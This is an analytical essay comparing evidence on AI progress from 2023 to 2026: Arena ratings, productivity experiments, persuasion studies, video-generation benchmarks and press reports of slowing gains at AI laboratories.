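The actual leader at the end of 2024 was Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental Google model. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that it took first place on 6 December. Neither snapshot lists it, so the comparison uses o1 instead, which probably makes the gain in 2024 look slightly too small.

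On all requests, GPT-4 is 63 points above GPT-3.5, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−63/400)), or 59 percent. o1 is 115 points above GPT-4, which gives 66 percent. On hard requests, the expected win rates are 61 and 66 percent. GPT-4 would therefore get about three in five votes against GPT-3.5 from people who didn't know which model they were reading, although many people remember that step as a revolution. This fits OpenAI's remark that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation.

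The best rating on all requests rose by 89 points in 2023 (from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo) and by another 89 in 2024. The top model of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, is rated 1486 in the same snapshot, a gain of 84. Each rating has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, so the three gains are indistinguishable. On hard requests, the best rating rose by 86 points in 2023 and 105 in 2024.

The pause in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons reappears in the Arena scores when years are counted from mid-March. Scores rose 63 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 35 over the next year (to Claude 3 Opus), and 122 over the year after that (to GPT-4.5). Claude 3 Opus first passed GPT-4 on the Arena in March 2024, at the end of the slow year, and Willison (2024) again remarked on how long rivals had taken to catch up.

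### Style, easy requests and selective entries

Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers. The Arena can estimate how much length and formatting affect the votes and subtract the effect, an adjustment it calls style control. In a copy of the April 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, the adjustment moves the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet up from 32nd to 15th and o1-mini down from 19th to 26th. The February 2026 snapshot places Claude 3.5 Sonnet well above o1-mini, so the snapshot's ratings almost certainly include the adjustment.

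Raw vote scores give more support to the view that 2023 was the best year. In December 2023, LMSYS scored the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 1106, GPT-4 at 1201 and GPT-4 Turbo at 1217, a gain of 111 points for the year. By the raw scores of April 2025, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4 had grown from 16 points to 64. Adding that to the earlier gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 makes the 2023 gain 159 points. In the same April scores, o1 was 101 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Counting Gemini-Exp-1206 would make the 2024 gain somewhat larger, but the 2023 gain may well still be the larger of the two. Anyone who thinks a well-laid-out answer is a better answer has some reason to prefer the raw scores.

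Votes can measure less when requests are easy, because if both models handle a request well, voters choose by taste. By early 2024 the average request on the site was about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. The differences between models can be much larger on harder work. Around the end of 2024, Willison showed a separate leaderboard for building web applications, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1213 and Gemini-Exp-1206 scored 1017. That gap implies that people would prefer Claude's web applications about three times out of four, even though the Gemini model was the overall leader in general chat.

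The effect seems to have grown since. On 22 November 2026 the Arena's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1527, only 41 points above Gemini 3 Pro's rating in February. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 1503 on both dates, so the scale had hardly moved. With five weeks of 2026 left, the year's gain was roughly half that of earlier years. This is the clearest sign of shrinking gains in any of the measures so far, and it came in the same year as the largest yearly gain on Epoch AI's index.

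Anthropic's models show how far the two measures have diverged. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index, close to a normal year's progress. On the Arena, Fable 5 has 1504 points and Fable 5.2 has 1502, no better than Opus 4.6 from February. The site now introduces its leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The Arena scores may be flat because everyday chat has little room left for improvement or because Anthropic put its effort elsewhere, and the votes don't show which.

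Companies can also choose what they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would on average be about 10 points too high through luck, which is small compared with a yearly gain of 89. Deliberate tuning could add more. Willison quotes the site's April 2025 statement that Meta had customised its Llama 4 entry for human preference. Like training for benchmarks, such tuning may have inflated the later gains.

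The site also has no votes from 2022. The GPT-3.5 in the table is a version from January 2024, and nobody can measure how much users would have preferred it to the models of 2021. Early leaderboards are a poor substitute because the site started with open models that were far from the frontier, then added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the same time in its second weekly update. Arena reports that the average score of its top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500, but the first part of that rise mostly reflects which models the site offered.

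### Voters who became harder to please

Arena ratings are relative, so a voter can prefer the newer model every time without being more satisfied than a year earlier. The "both are bad" button gives a rough measure of satisfaction. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. They assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a minimum standard. Because the models were fixed, a rise in rejections must come from the voters, their requests or the website.

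The share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 percent. In 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share went from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024, and it rose in every pair. People had become less willing to accept either answer, but they had not changed their minds about which was better, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

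Chen and colleagues found the same rise within individual voters. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison made no difference. This pattern suggests that standards rose slowly as people got used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere. The evidence is limited because the data identify voters only by network address and omit the text of the requests. People may have asked harder things in ways that the available labels missed, though rejections also rose on easy English requests.

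Across the site as a whole, voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against an average one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4 percent of comparisons at the start of that period and 20.6 percent at the end. Someone who judged progress by how often a chatbot disappointed them could sincerely have reported no progress over those fifteen months.

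Some complaints had stronger evidence behind them. LMSYS found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 49 points below the March version. It wasn't sure whether the model or the voters had changed, so it brought the March version back to collect new votes.

### Professionals with older and newer models

A vote takes seconds, and the voter faces no penalty if it is wrong. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, instead paid 300 professional translators to do jobs of about ten minutes each, from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. After one job without help, each translator did five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models chosen at random. Three experienced translators graded every result on a seven-point scale, and high grades earned a bonus.

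The translators worked 12.3 percent faster with a model that had used ten times as much training compute. Their grades rose by 0.25 points, and their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1 percent. Translators who had been slow on the first job saved 21.1 percent of their time per tenfold increase, while fast ones saved 4.9 percent. A skilled translator could easily have noticed little improvement in the newer models while a less skilled colleague found them much better.

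Merali's estimates also help explain why ChatGPT felt like such a large step. He calculates that a model of the size available in 2020 or 2021 would provide 55 percent of the benefit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, and that a model ten times that size would provide 73 percent. Going from no model to a weak one therefore helped about as much as three further tenfold increases in compute. Most people first made that change in the winter of 2022 to 2023, so later models could not give them the same gain again.

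The 13 translation models differed in compute by only a little more than a hundredfold, and Merali fitted a straight line to the results. A straight line can show that larger models helped more, but fitting one means assuming that each tenfold increase in compute helps by the same amount.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second experiment under the same main title, measures change by year more directly. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendors' contracts. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants again worked alone or with one of 13 models. For each year later that a model was released, tasks took about 8 percent less time. That saves two minutes on a 25-minute task, which matters to an employer but is easy for a worker to miss.

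Merali treats the people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. If his regression includes them without a separate adjustment, part of the 8 percent is the benefit of having any AI at all. The estimated effect of compute alone, about 6 percent per tenfold increase, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p ≈ 0.31), so his division of the yearly gain into 56 percent from compute and 44 percent from better methods is little more than a guess. Here too, fitting a straight line can't show whether the gain was larger in one year than in the next.

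Merali had experts grade the quality of the models' unedited answers to the analytical tasks. Those grades rose by half a point per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.52, while people working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

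Merali suggests that people settle for a certain quality, or pull the work back towards their own level. The second explanation seems more likely, because the bonus required a grade of 5, so most people had a reason to aim higher. The translators' grades rose with better models, so the limit isn't universal. Where it applies, a manager who saw only the finished reports would conclude that AI had stopped improving. Few other studies can show how common the limit is, because newer measures of professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's AI Productivity Index, generally grade what a model produces by itself.

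### Larger models and political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion offer the best support for diminishing returns. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished sharply. The frontier models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

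The larger models' advantage seemed to come from merely completing the task, which meant writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model does both every time, it has little to gain from extra size. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that larger models would not make such messages much more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then tested other ways of making models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 19 models discussed 707 issues in experiments with 76,977 participants. Post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Both could increase persuasiveness more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person. They worked by getting the model to give more information, but they also made its claims less accurate.

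The earlier curve was therefore accurate about size but a poor guide to persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this reading. It compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Earlier systems had been no more persuasive than people on average and had failed to match professional debaters. The studies used different formats, so they don't show when the improvement happened, but persuasion clearly had not reached its limit in 2024.

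### Steady ability and uneven usefulness

A model's usefulness depends on the task as well as on its ability. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking a model's attempt takes 10. If the attempt fails, the person has to do the task anyway. If the model succeeds with probability p, using it saves 60p − 10 minutes on average, so it saves time only if p is above 1/6.

In this example, the model's ability rises by the same amount every year, adding 2 to its log-odds of success on every task. The table covers an easy task, which the model can do half the time in the first year, and a hard task, on which its log-odds are always 4 lower than on the easy one.

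| Year | Success on easy task | Minutes saved | Success on hard task | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 43 | 12% | 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 49 | 50% | 20 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 50 | 88% | 43 |

Suppose two people use the same steadily improving model. One has only the easy task, gains 23 minutes in the second year, 6 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and would reasonably say that progress is ending. The other has only the hard task and saves no time for two years, then starts saving 20 minutes almost all at once.

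Most Arena requests resemble the easy task, and so does writing a coherent political message. The hard task resembles some of the work in Merali's second experiment, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Newer models reduced the time people took on tasks like that, which need several steps and outside tools, by 4.8 percent a year, compared with 10.7 percent for analysis and writing. The 4.8 percent figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But Merali's participants had a text chatbot that could not open a spreadsheet or send an email. A model that could do both might have saved them far more time without being any better at reasoning.

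## Generated video

By most measures, language models barely improved between March 2023 and March 2024. But on 15 February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, which could generate up to a minute of detailed video from a written description. Video generators use different methods from chatbots and were at a much earlier stage in 2022, so their development is a partly separate test of whether AI progress slowed after GPT-4.

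### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real clips, in amounts from slight to total, and teaching the model to recover the originals. To make a new clip, a program starts with pure noise and applies the model many times, removing some of the noise each time. The user's text guides the result.

Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a close relative of this method, called flow matching, whose mathematics is simpler. Let X₀ be noise and X₁ a real clip. Leaving out a tiny constant, the mixture at stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, is

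Xₜ = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁

As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the clip, with velocity X₁ − X₀. The model learns to predict this velocity from only the mixture, t and the text. It can then generate a new clip by starting with fresh noise and following its predictions in small steps.

Recent systems do this on a compressed version of the video, because there are too many raw pixels. Movie Gen reduces the height, the width and the number of frames each by a factor of eight. A 16-second clip still contains about 73,000 patches, and the model has to make them all consistent with one another.

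The hardest part of generating video is keeping objects the same from frame to frame. *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) turned an image generator into Meta's first well-known video generator by adding layers that pass information between frames. Before training, those layers have no effect, so the system produces unrelated pictures that all match the text, such as a different dog in every frame.

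Enlarging a small clip causes a related problem. The enlarging model has to add detail, such as the texture of fur, and the clip flickers if that detail differs between frames. To prevent this, Singer and colleagues ran one enlarging model on several frames at once. Doing the same with the final enlarging model would have taken too much memory, so it processed each frame separately but started from the same noise every time. Consistency is harder to maintain in longer clips, because an object that disappears behind something may need to look the same when it returns hundreds of frames later.

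### The leading systems from 2022 to 2024

The table compares systems with published specifications. The figures for Google's Imagen Video come from *Image Generation Models* (2026). The 2023 figures come from *VideoCrafter1* (2023) and from Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues' *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023). The two entries for Sora come from OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

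| System | Date | Longest clip | Frame size in pixels | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video (Meta) | September 2022 | 76 frames, or 3 seconds at 24 a second | 768 × 768 | none |
| Imagen Video (Google) | 2022 | 5.3 seconds | 1280 × 768 | none |
| VideoCrafter1 | October 2023 | 2 seconds | 1024 × 576 | open model |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | November 2023 | 25 frames, or 1 second at 24 a second | 1024 × 576 | open model |
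| Sora, as previewed | February 2024 | 60 seconds | 1920 × 1080 | selected testers and artists |
| Movie Gen (Meta) | October 2024 | 16 seconds | 1920 × 1080, after enlarging | none |
| Sora, as released | December 2024 | 20 seconds | up to 1920 × 1080 | public |

Imagen Video made longer and larger clips in 2022 than the open models of 2023, but most of each clip was detail added to a much smaller video. According to *Dreamix* (2023), Imagen Video's first model produced 16 frames of 24 by 40 pixels, and six further models enlarged them and filled in the frames between. The first model therefore produced one pixel for every 8,192 in the finished clip.

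The main change in 2023 was wider public access to the technology. When Singer and colleagues tested Make-A-Video, they knew of only one public system that could make video from any text, CogVideo. In 2023 the Chinese company Alibaba released ModelScope, an open model, and the American company Runway released Gen-2, a commercial service. The open models in the table followed.

In 2024, several companies offered much better video generators before OpenAI did. By October, Meta's researchers could generate clips on the websites of Runway (Gen-3), Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou (Kling 1.5). Google introduced Veo in May and Veo 2 in December.

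Sora's preview and its release should count as separate events. In February 2024, OpenAI gave access only to safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers, according to OpenAI's *Sora*. Everyone else saw clips that OpenAI had chosen. The version OpenAI released to the public ten months later made clips a third as long as OpenAI had promised in the preview.

Even the chosen clips had faults. OpenAI wrote that Sora kept people and objects consistent over time "often, though not always". *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes a clip of a pirate battle in a cup, in which the rim of the cup rises out of the waves after the camera has moved past it.

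### The change of design before Sora

Make-A-Video and Imagen Video were chains of separate models, each enlarging the output of the one before. *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that researchers largely stopped using such chains once they could run diffusion in a compressed space. Stable Video Diffusion used a compressed space too, but it was still built on an image generator, with layers added to link the frames.

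Much of the improvement in 2023 came from the training data. Blattmann and colleagues removed clips with little motion, a lot of written text or poor picture quality. In one experiment, people preferred a model trained on the remaining quarter of the clips to one trained on all of them.

Sora instead used a transformer, the network design behind language models. It cut a compressed clip into patches, each covering a small area for a short time, and handled them much as a language model handles pieces of words. A single model could therefore learn from videos of any length or shape. OpenAI also found that clip quality improved markedly with more training compute. Others had already combined transformers with diffusion for images, so Sora's advance was mostly applying the combination to video on a large scale.

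### Will Smith eating spaghetti

The best-known comparison of video generators uses a joke prompt, the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. Someone made a grotesque clip of it with ModelScope in March 2023, and people have tried the same request on new models ever since. Stanford HAI shows results from three versions of Pika, a commercial generator, dated December 2023, October 2024 and February 2025, and calls the improvement dramatic.

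The request is harder than it looks because food has to change shape and disappear as someone eats it. OpenAI listed eating among the actions that Sora sometimes got wrong. But a single request, with no scoring rule and no count of discarded attempts, can't show how much video generation improved in general. Developers also know the request and can prepare for it.

ModelScope was a free research model, so comparing its clip with the output of a leading commercial product exaggerates the progress between them. The Pika series avoids this problem by staying with one company, but it starts in December 2023, so it can't show how much the technology improved during 2023.

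### Fréchet video distance

The most common automatic measure is the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. A network trained to recognize human actions converts every real and generated clip into a list of numbers, called features. FVD then compares the two collections of features:

FVD = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

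Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated clips. The matrices Σᵣ and Σ_g describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower distance is better.

With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real clips have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A model whose clips have an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a distance of 4 + 1 = 5. A model that makes the same clip every time, with a feature value of 10, gets 0 + 9 = 9. FVD therefore penalizes a lack of variety as well as a lack of realism.

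Blattmann and colleagues collected scores on UCF-101, a set of clips of human actions, for models that had not trained on it. The scores are Fréchet video distances, so lower is better. The best score fell 48 percent from CogVideo (702) to Make-A-Video (367), both from 2022, and then 34 percent to Stable Video Diffusion (242) in November 2023. Two of the systems between Make-A-Video and Stable Video Diffusion scored worse than Make-A-Video, and a third, PYOCO, scored only slightly better, at 355.

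This series ends just before the year of most interest. Meta did not use FVD to compare Movie Gen with its rivals, because its researchers found that the measure does not agree with human judgements of quality. On UCF-101, FVD is calculated from only 16 frames, or half a second of video. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that FVD is essentially unable to detect unrealistic repetition over longer periods. It also warned that scores from different papers may not be comparable, since even image compression settings affect them. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) gives an example in which FVD gives better scores to clips so inconsistent over time that most people would reject them. OpenAI did not publish an FVD score for Sora, but such a score would therefore have missed much of what Sora did better.

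### Separate scores for separate qualities

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divided video quality into separate dimensions, each with its own automatic test, and checked the results against human preferences. Separate scores matter because one quality can improve at the expense of another. For example, a nearly still clip is easy to keep consistent, and a single total could hide the lack of motion. *VBench++* (2024) extended the method to models that animate a given picture.

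A similar test, Video-Bench, scores models from 2023 and 2024 on the same scale. GPT-4o assigns the scores, which match human ratings more closely than earlier automatic measures did. The results in the table are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Quality, out of 5 | Best 2023 system | Kling (2024) | Gen-3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness and clarity of the image | 3.78 (Pika) | 4.26 | 4.66 |
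| Visual appeal | 3.76 (Pika) | 3.82 | 4.44 |
| Consistency over time | 3.90 (Show-1) | 4.38 | 4.74 |
| Motion | 2.90 (Show-1) | 3.11 | 3.99 |

Gen-3 beat the best 2023 score on every quality by 0.7 to 1.1 points, with the largest gain in motion. Kling's gains were much smaller, especially in visual appeal and motion. The comparison probably overstates progress in 2024 because it leaves out Gen-2 and Stable Video Diffusion. It also includes nothing from 2022, so it can't show whether the gain in 2023 was larger or smaller than the gain in 2024.

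### Preference tests and their sponsors

In a preference test, people watch clips from two models and choose the better one. Developers ran all the main tests of this period themselves, and each developer found its own model at least as good as competing models.

In 2022 Meta showed raters pairs of clips for 300 requests, with five people judging each pair. The raters preferred the quality of Meta's Make-A-Video to that of CogVideo 77 percent of the time. In 2023 Stability AI reported that voters preferred its model to Gen-2 and Pika, but in that test the models animated a given picture rather than making a video from text alone.

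Meta tested Movie Gen on 1,003 requests and took the majority of three raters on overall quality. For Gen-3, Luma and Kling, it used clips that were not hand-picked. Sora was not yet public, so Meta had to use the examples on OpenAI's website. Assuming OpenAI had picked its best clips, Meta chose the best of five of its own for each request. Google's test of Veo 2, which Stanford HAI describes as internal, also counted ties.

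| Model and sponsor | Opponent | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen (Meta), October 2024 | Luma | 60.6 |
| | Runway Gen-3 | 35.0 |
| | Sora, published examples | 8.2 |
| | Kling 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Veo 2 (Google), December 2024 | Sora Turbo | 32.1 |
| | MiniMax | 24.2 |
| | Movie Gen | 23.2 |
| | Kling 1.5 | 16.9 |

Meta puts the standard deviation of its overall results at about 5 points, so Movie Gen and Kling were level and Movie Gen's lead over Sora was modest. Meta's and Google's results agree fairly well. In both tests Kling came closest to the model made by the company running the test, and Google's raters also placed Movie Gen ahead of Sora. This agreement makes the order of the rivals more believable, but it does little to confirm the size of Veo 2's lead in Google's test.

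Movie Gen appears in both tests, so it allows an indirect comparison of Gen-3 and Veo 2. If a tie counts as half a win, Movie Gen won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with Gen-3, and Veo 2 won 61.6 percent of its comparisons with Movie Gen. Adding the two gaps in log-odds gives 0.73 + 0.47 = 1.20, so Veo 2 should beat Gen-3 about 77 percent of the time. Both models came out in 2024, yet the gap between them is as large as the one between CogVideo and Make-A-Video. The estimate is rough because the tests used different raters and Google had an interest in a large lead, but it suggests that video products improved quickly during 2024.

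There is no similar link between 2022 and 2023 or between 2023 and 2024. FVD covers 2022 and 2023, and Video-Bench covers 2023 and 2024, but none of these measures covers all three years.

### Good pictures and impossible motion

A clip can look excellent and still show something impossible. Meta's raters put Movie Gen 37 points ahead of Kling 1.5 on realism, but the two differed by only 0.5 points on how natural the motion was. Kling produced larger movements, which sometimes distorted the moving objects.

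OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards a simulator of the physical world, but acknowledged that it could not properly model breaking glass. Several research groups then tested how well video models follow physical laws. *VideoPhy* (June 2024) found that both open and closed models "significantly lack" physical common sense. *Towards World Simulator* (2024) introduced a test of 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five rules it obeys. For example, objects must not pass through each other, float, or start moving without a force.

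Another test, Physics-IQ, comes from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) and covers subjects such as fluids, optics and magnetism. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) compared results on Physics-IQ and three other tests. No model did well on all four, and there was a clear gap between how fluent the videos looked and how consistently they obeyed physics. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) also found a large gap.

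These findings mainly show how far the models fell short, not how fast they were improving. VBench-2.0, a successor to VBench that emphasizes physics, common sense and realistic people, gives some idea of the pace after 2024. In Stanford HAI's 2026 figures, a low-resolution version of Sora scores 58.4 percent, Kling 1.6 scores 59.0, and Google's Veo 3, from 2025, scores 66.7. A Google DeepMind study found that Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without being trained for those tasks, and that it beat Veo 2 on every task with a numerical score.

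### The larger step and its timing

The evidence suggests that generated video improved more in 2024 than in 2023. At the end of 2023, the best open models made clips of a second or two. A year later, the public could make 20 seconds of video at a much higher resolution, and videos from the leading products looked better and moved more convincingly on Video-Bench. Stanford HAI also called 2024 a significant leap. Short clips improved by about a third on FVD in 2023, a smaller proportional gain than during 2022.

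This conclusion is less secure than the one for language models, especially because scores are missing for Gen-2, which may well have been the best product of 2023. There is also a reasonable case for 2023 if progress is judged by what people could do for the first time, because video generation became widely available that year.

Video models improved on a different schedule from language models. If years are counted from mid-March, OpenAI previewed Sora in the year when language models hardly improved. OpenAI must have done much of the work on Sora in 2023, so research may have advanced faster than products that year. The best public video models arrived later in 2024, around the same time as the first reasoning models. Video models gained from transformers, better data and more compute, while language models improved largely through reinforcement learning. This progress in video is hard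 to reconcile with a general slowdown in AI after GPT-4.

### Video generation in late 2026

Clip length has grown much more slowly since 2024. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts standard clips in November 2026 at 15 to 30 seconds. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30 seconds at a time and accepts up to 50 reference items, such as pictures and sounds (新浪网, *视频生成技术演进 AI助力实体产业发展*, 2026). Kling 4.0 also reaches 30 seconds, in 4K (钛媒体, *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*). The released version of Sora could already make 20-second clips in December 2024, and the one-minute video OpenAI previewed that February is still longer than these models can generate at once.

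Progress in generated video appears to have slowed sharply if measured only by clip length, but sound is now standard, an open model ranks among the top three in blind votes, and prices have fallen. One new model, Vidu Q4 Preview, costs as little as 0.09 yuan (about one US cent) per second of video.

OpenAI closed Sora in the first half of 2026 because of commercial problems, according to 王's *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (2026). DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reported in early November that OpenAI seemed to be preparing to bring it back. The closure is weak evidence about the technology, since rival products continued to improve.

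On 5 November, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on two Arena video leaderboards, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了*, which compares four other leading models. The article also lists complaints from people who use such models for work: a character's face can change between shots, Chinese writing on signs comes out garbled, and noodles still look obviously fake when lifted with chopsticks.

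General-purpose models can now avoid some of these problems by making videos with code and design software. DoNews describes Claude Opus 5.5 producing a promotional film by writing code, finding material and adding a voice and animation. A user can change one shot by editing a few lines of code, without regenerating the whole clip. GPT-6 Astra can operate three-dimensional design programs such as Blender and can turn a single instruction into a finished video with a script, narration and music. The measures from 2022 to 2024 would not measure this kind of progress because they all judge short clips one at a time.

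## Reports from inside the laboratories

Benchmarks, votes and preference tests cover only the models that developers decide to show. Developers' employees use new models months before the public can, and they also use some disappointing models that are never released. In November 2024 several news organisations published accounts from such employees, and Gary Marcus treated these as confirmation that progress had slowed.

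### Four reports in five days

The first report appeared on 9 November 2024 in The Information, a subscription technology news site. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. Their main example was Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who had tested Orion found it better than the company's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion was better at language but not consistently better at programming, and that it might cost more to run.

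OpenAI employees and researchers gave a shortage of good training text as one reason, in a passage that the Marketing AI Institute quotes. Developers had already used most of what the public web offered, so OpenAI had trained Orion partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, in this case GPT-4 and o1. It had also set up a team to work out how to keep improving models as new data ran short.

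On Monday, Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several laboratories trying to surpass GPT-4. On Wednesday, Bloomberg reported that Orion had improved less than OpenAI's engineers expected, that a coming version of Google's Gemini was also below internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The same day, The Information reported that Google was struggling to improve Gemini as fast as it had the year before. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collects all four reports. Its author had suspected a slowdown since December 2023, when Google's own benchmarks showed Gemini Ultra only slightly ahead of GPT-4.

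### What the sources could know

The sources were anonymous, but some had used Orion, so they knew more than anyone outside about whether it was much better than GPT-4. Their evidence was still thin, because they supplied no scores that outsiders could check and were comparing the unreleased model's improvement with their memory of an earlier one. The four reports were also not fully independent, since Bloomberg's partly repeated The Information's findings about Orion, and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

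Details also changed as other outlets passed them on. Gülen (2024), in *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*, wrote that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20 percent of its training, while *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the figure at 25 percent. The Decoder describes a risk that synthetic data would make Orion resemble older models, while the DeepLearning.AI article reports that OpenAI found this had happened.

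The small improvement is less surprising whether Orion matched GPT-4 after 20 percent of its training or after a quarter. If it was 20 percent, the remaining training increased its compute only fivefold, whereas GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. If every doubling of compute helps equally, a fivefold increase should produce about a third as much improvement as a hundredfold one (ln 5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.35). If it was a quarter, the increase was fourfold and the share is 0.30.

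This estimate is rough. An unfinished model is usually weaker than a finished one that used the same compute, so the last part of training may help more than the formula implies. GPT-4 also had better training methods than GPT-3, which makes the jump between them larger than compute alone would explain. Still, a much smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about what steady scaling would predict for a model with that history. The employees' disappointment is therefore good evidence that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but weak evidence that scaling had stopped working.

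Expectations probably mattered too. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Booth that his conversations with people at OpenAI and Anthropic gave him the impression that they had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. People who expected that much could find a model disappointing even if it was a large improvement by ordinary standards.

### Reactions and the interests behind them

Ilya Sutskever's reaction drew particular attention because he had been one of the best-known believers in scaling. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in May 2024, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that researchers were now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He thought that the gains from pretraining bigger models had levelled off and that the data were running out. But he said that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever.

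Sam Altman wrote "there is no wall" in reply to a post in which Marcus claimed the reports had proved him right. In an interview around the same time, Altman said that models would get "so much better, so quickly". Noam Brown, who helped create o1 at OpenAI, said most researchers there shared Altman's optimism. Brown called inference compute a new dimension for scaling, so his defence of overall progress did not depend on Orion performing well.

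Dario Amodei saw no sign of progress levelling off at Anthropic but acknowledged that it "could stop at any time". A company spokesperson told Booth that Anthropic had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. In June, Anthropic had promised to update Opus, its largest model, later that year, but in November Amodei would not give a date. This is consistent with the report of a delay, but a delay doesn't necessarily mean that the model was weak.

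The position of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was less clear. In mid-November, after an experimental Gemini model overtook GPT-4o on a popular leaderboard, he posted "more to come". Three weeks later, The Information reported that he had confirmed gains were getting harder to achieve. Marcus quoted that report in a post of 5 December, which Mind Matters (2024) reproduces in part. He recalled being ridiculed in 2022 and 2023 and presented Pichai as one more executive coming round to his view. Marcus had already told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." OpenAI released the full o1 on the day of Marcus's December post.

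All of these people had something to gain. Amodei said that Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it could not produce more powerful models. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it would have benefited if size stopped being an advantage. Marcus had been predicting a wall since 2022, and his reputation as a forecaster was at stake.

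The computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor made such interests a central theme of *Is AI progress slowing down?* (18 December 2024). They pointed out that Sutskever also had a reason to praise scaling when OpenAI was raising money. They thought the industry had changed its mind on the basis of little new information. In their view, it was becoming hard to claim that the next generation was merely a bit late, more than two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Once one company admitted problems, others could more easily do the same, and o1 let them say that they were moving to a better method.

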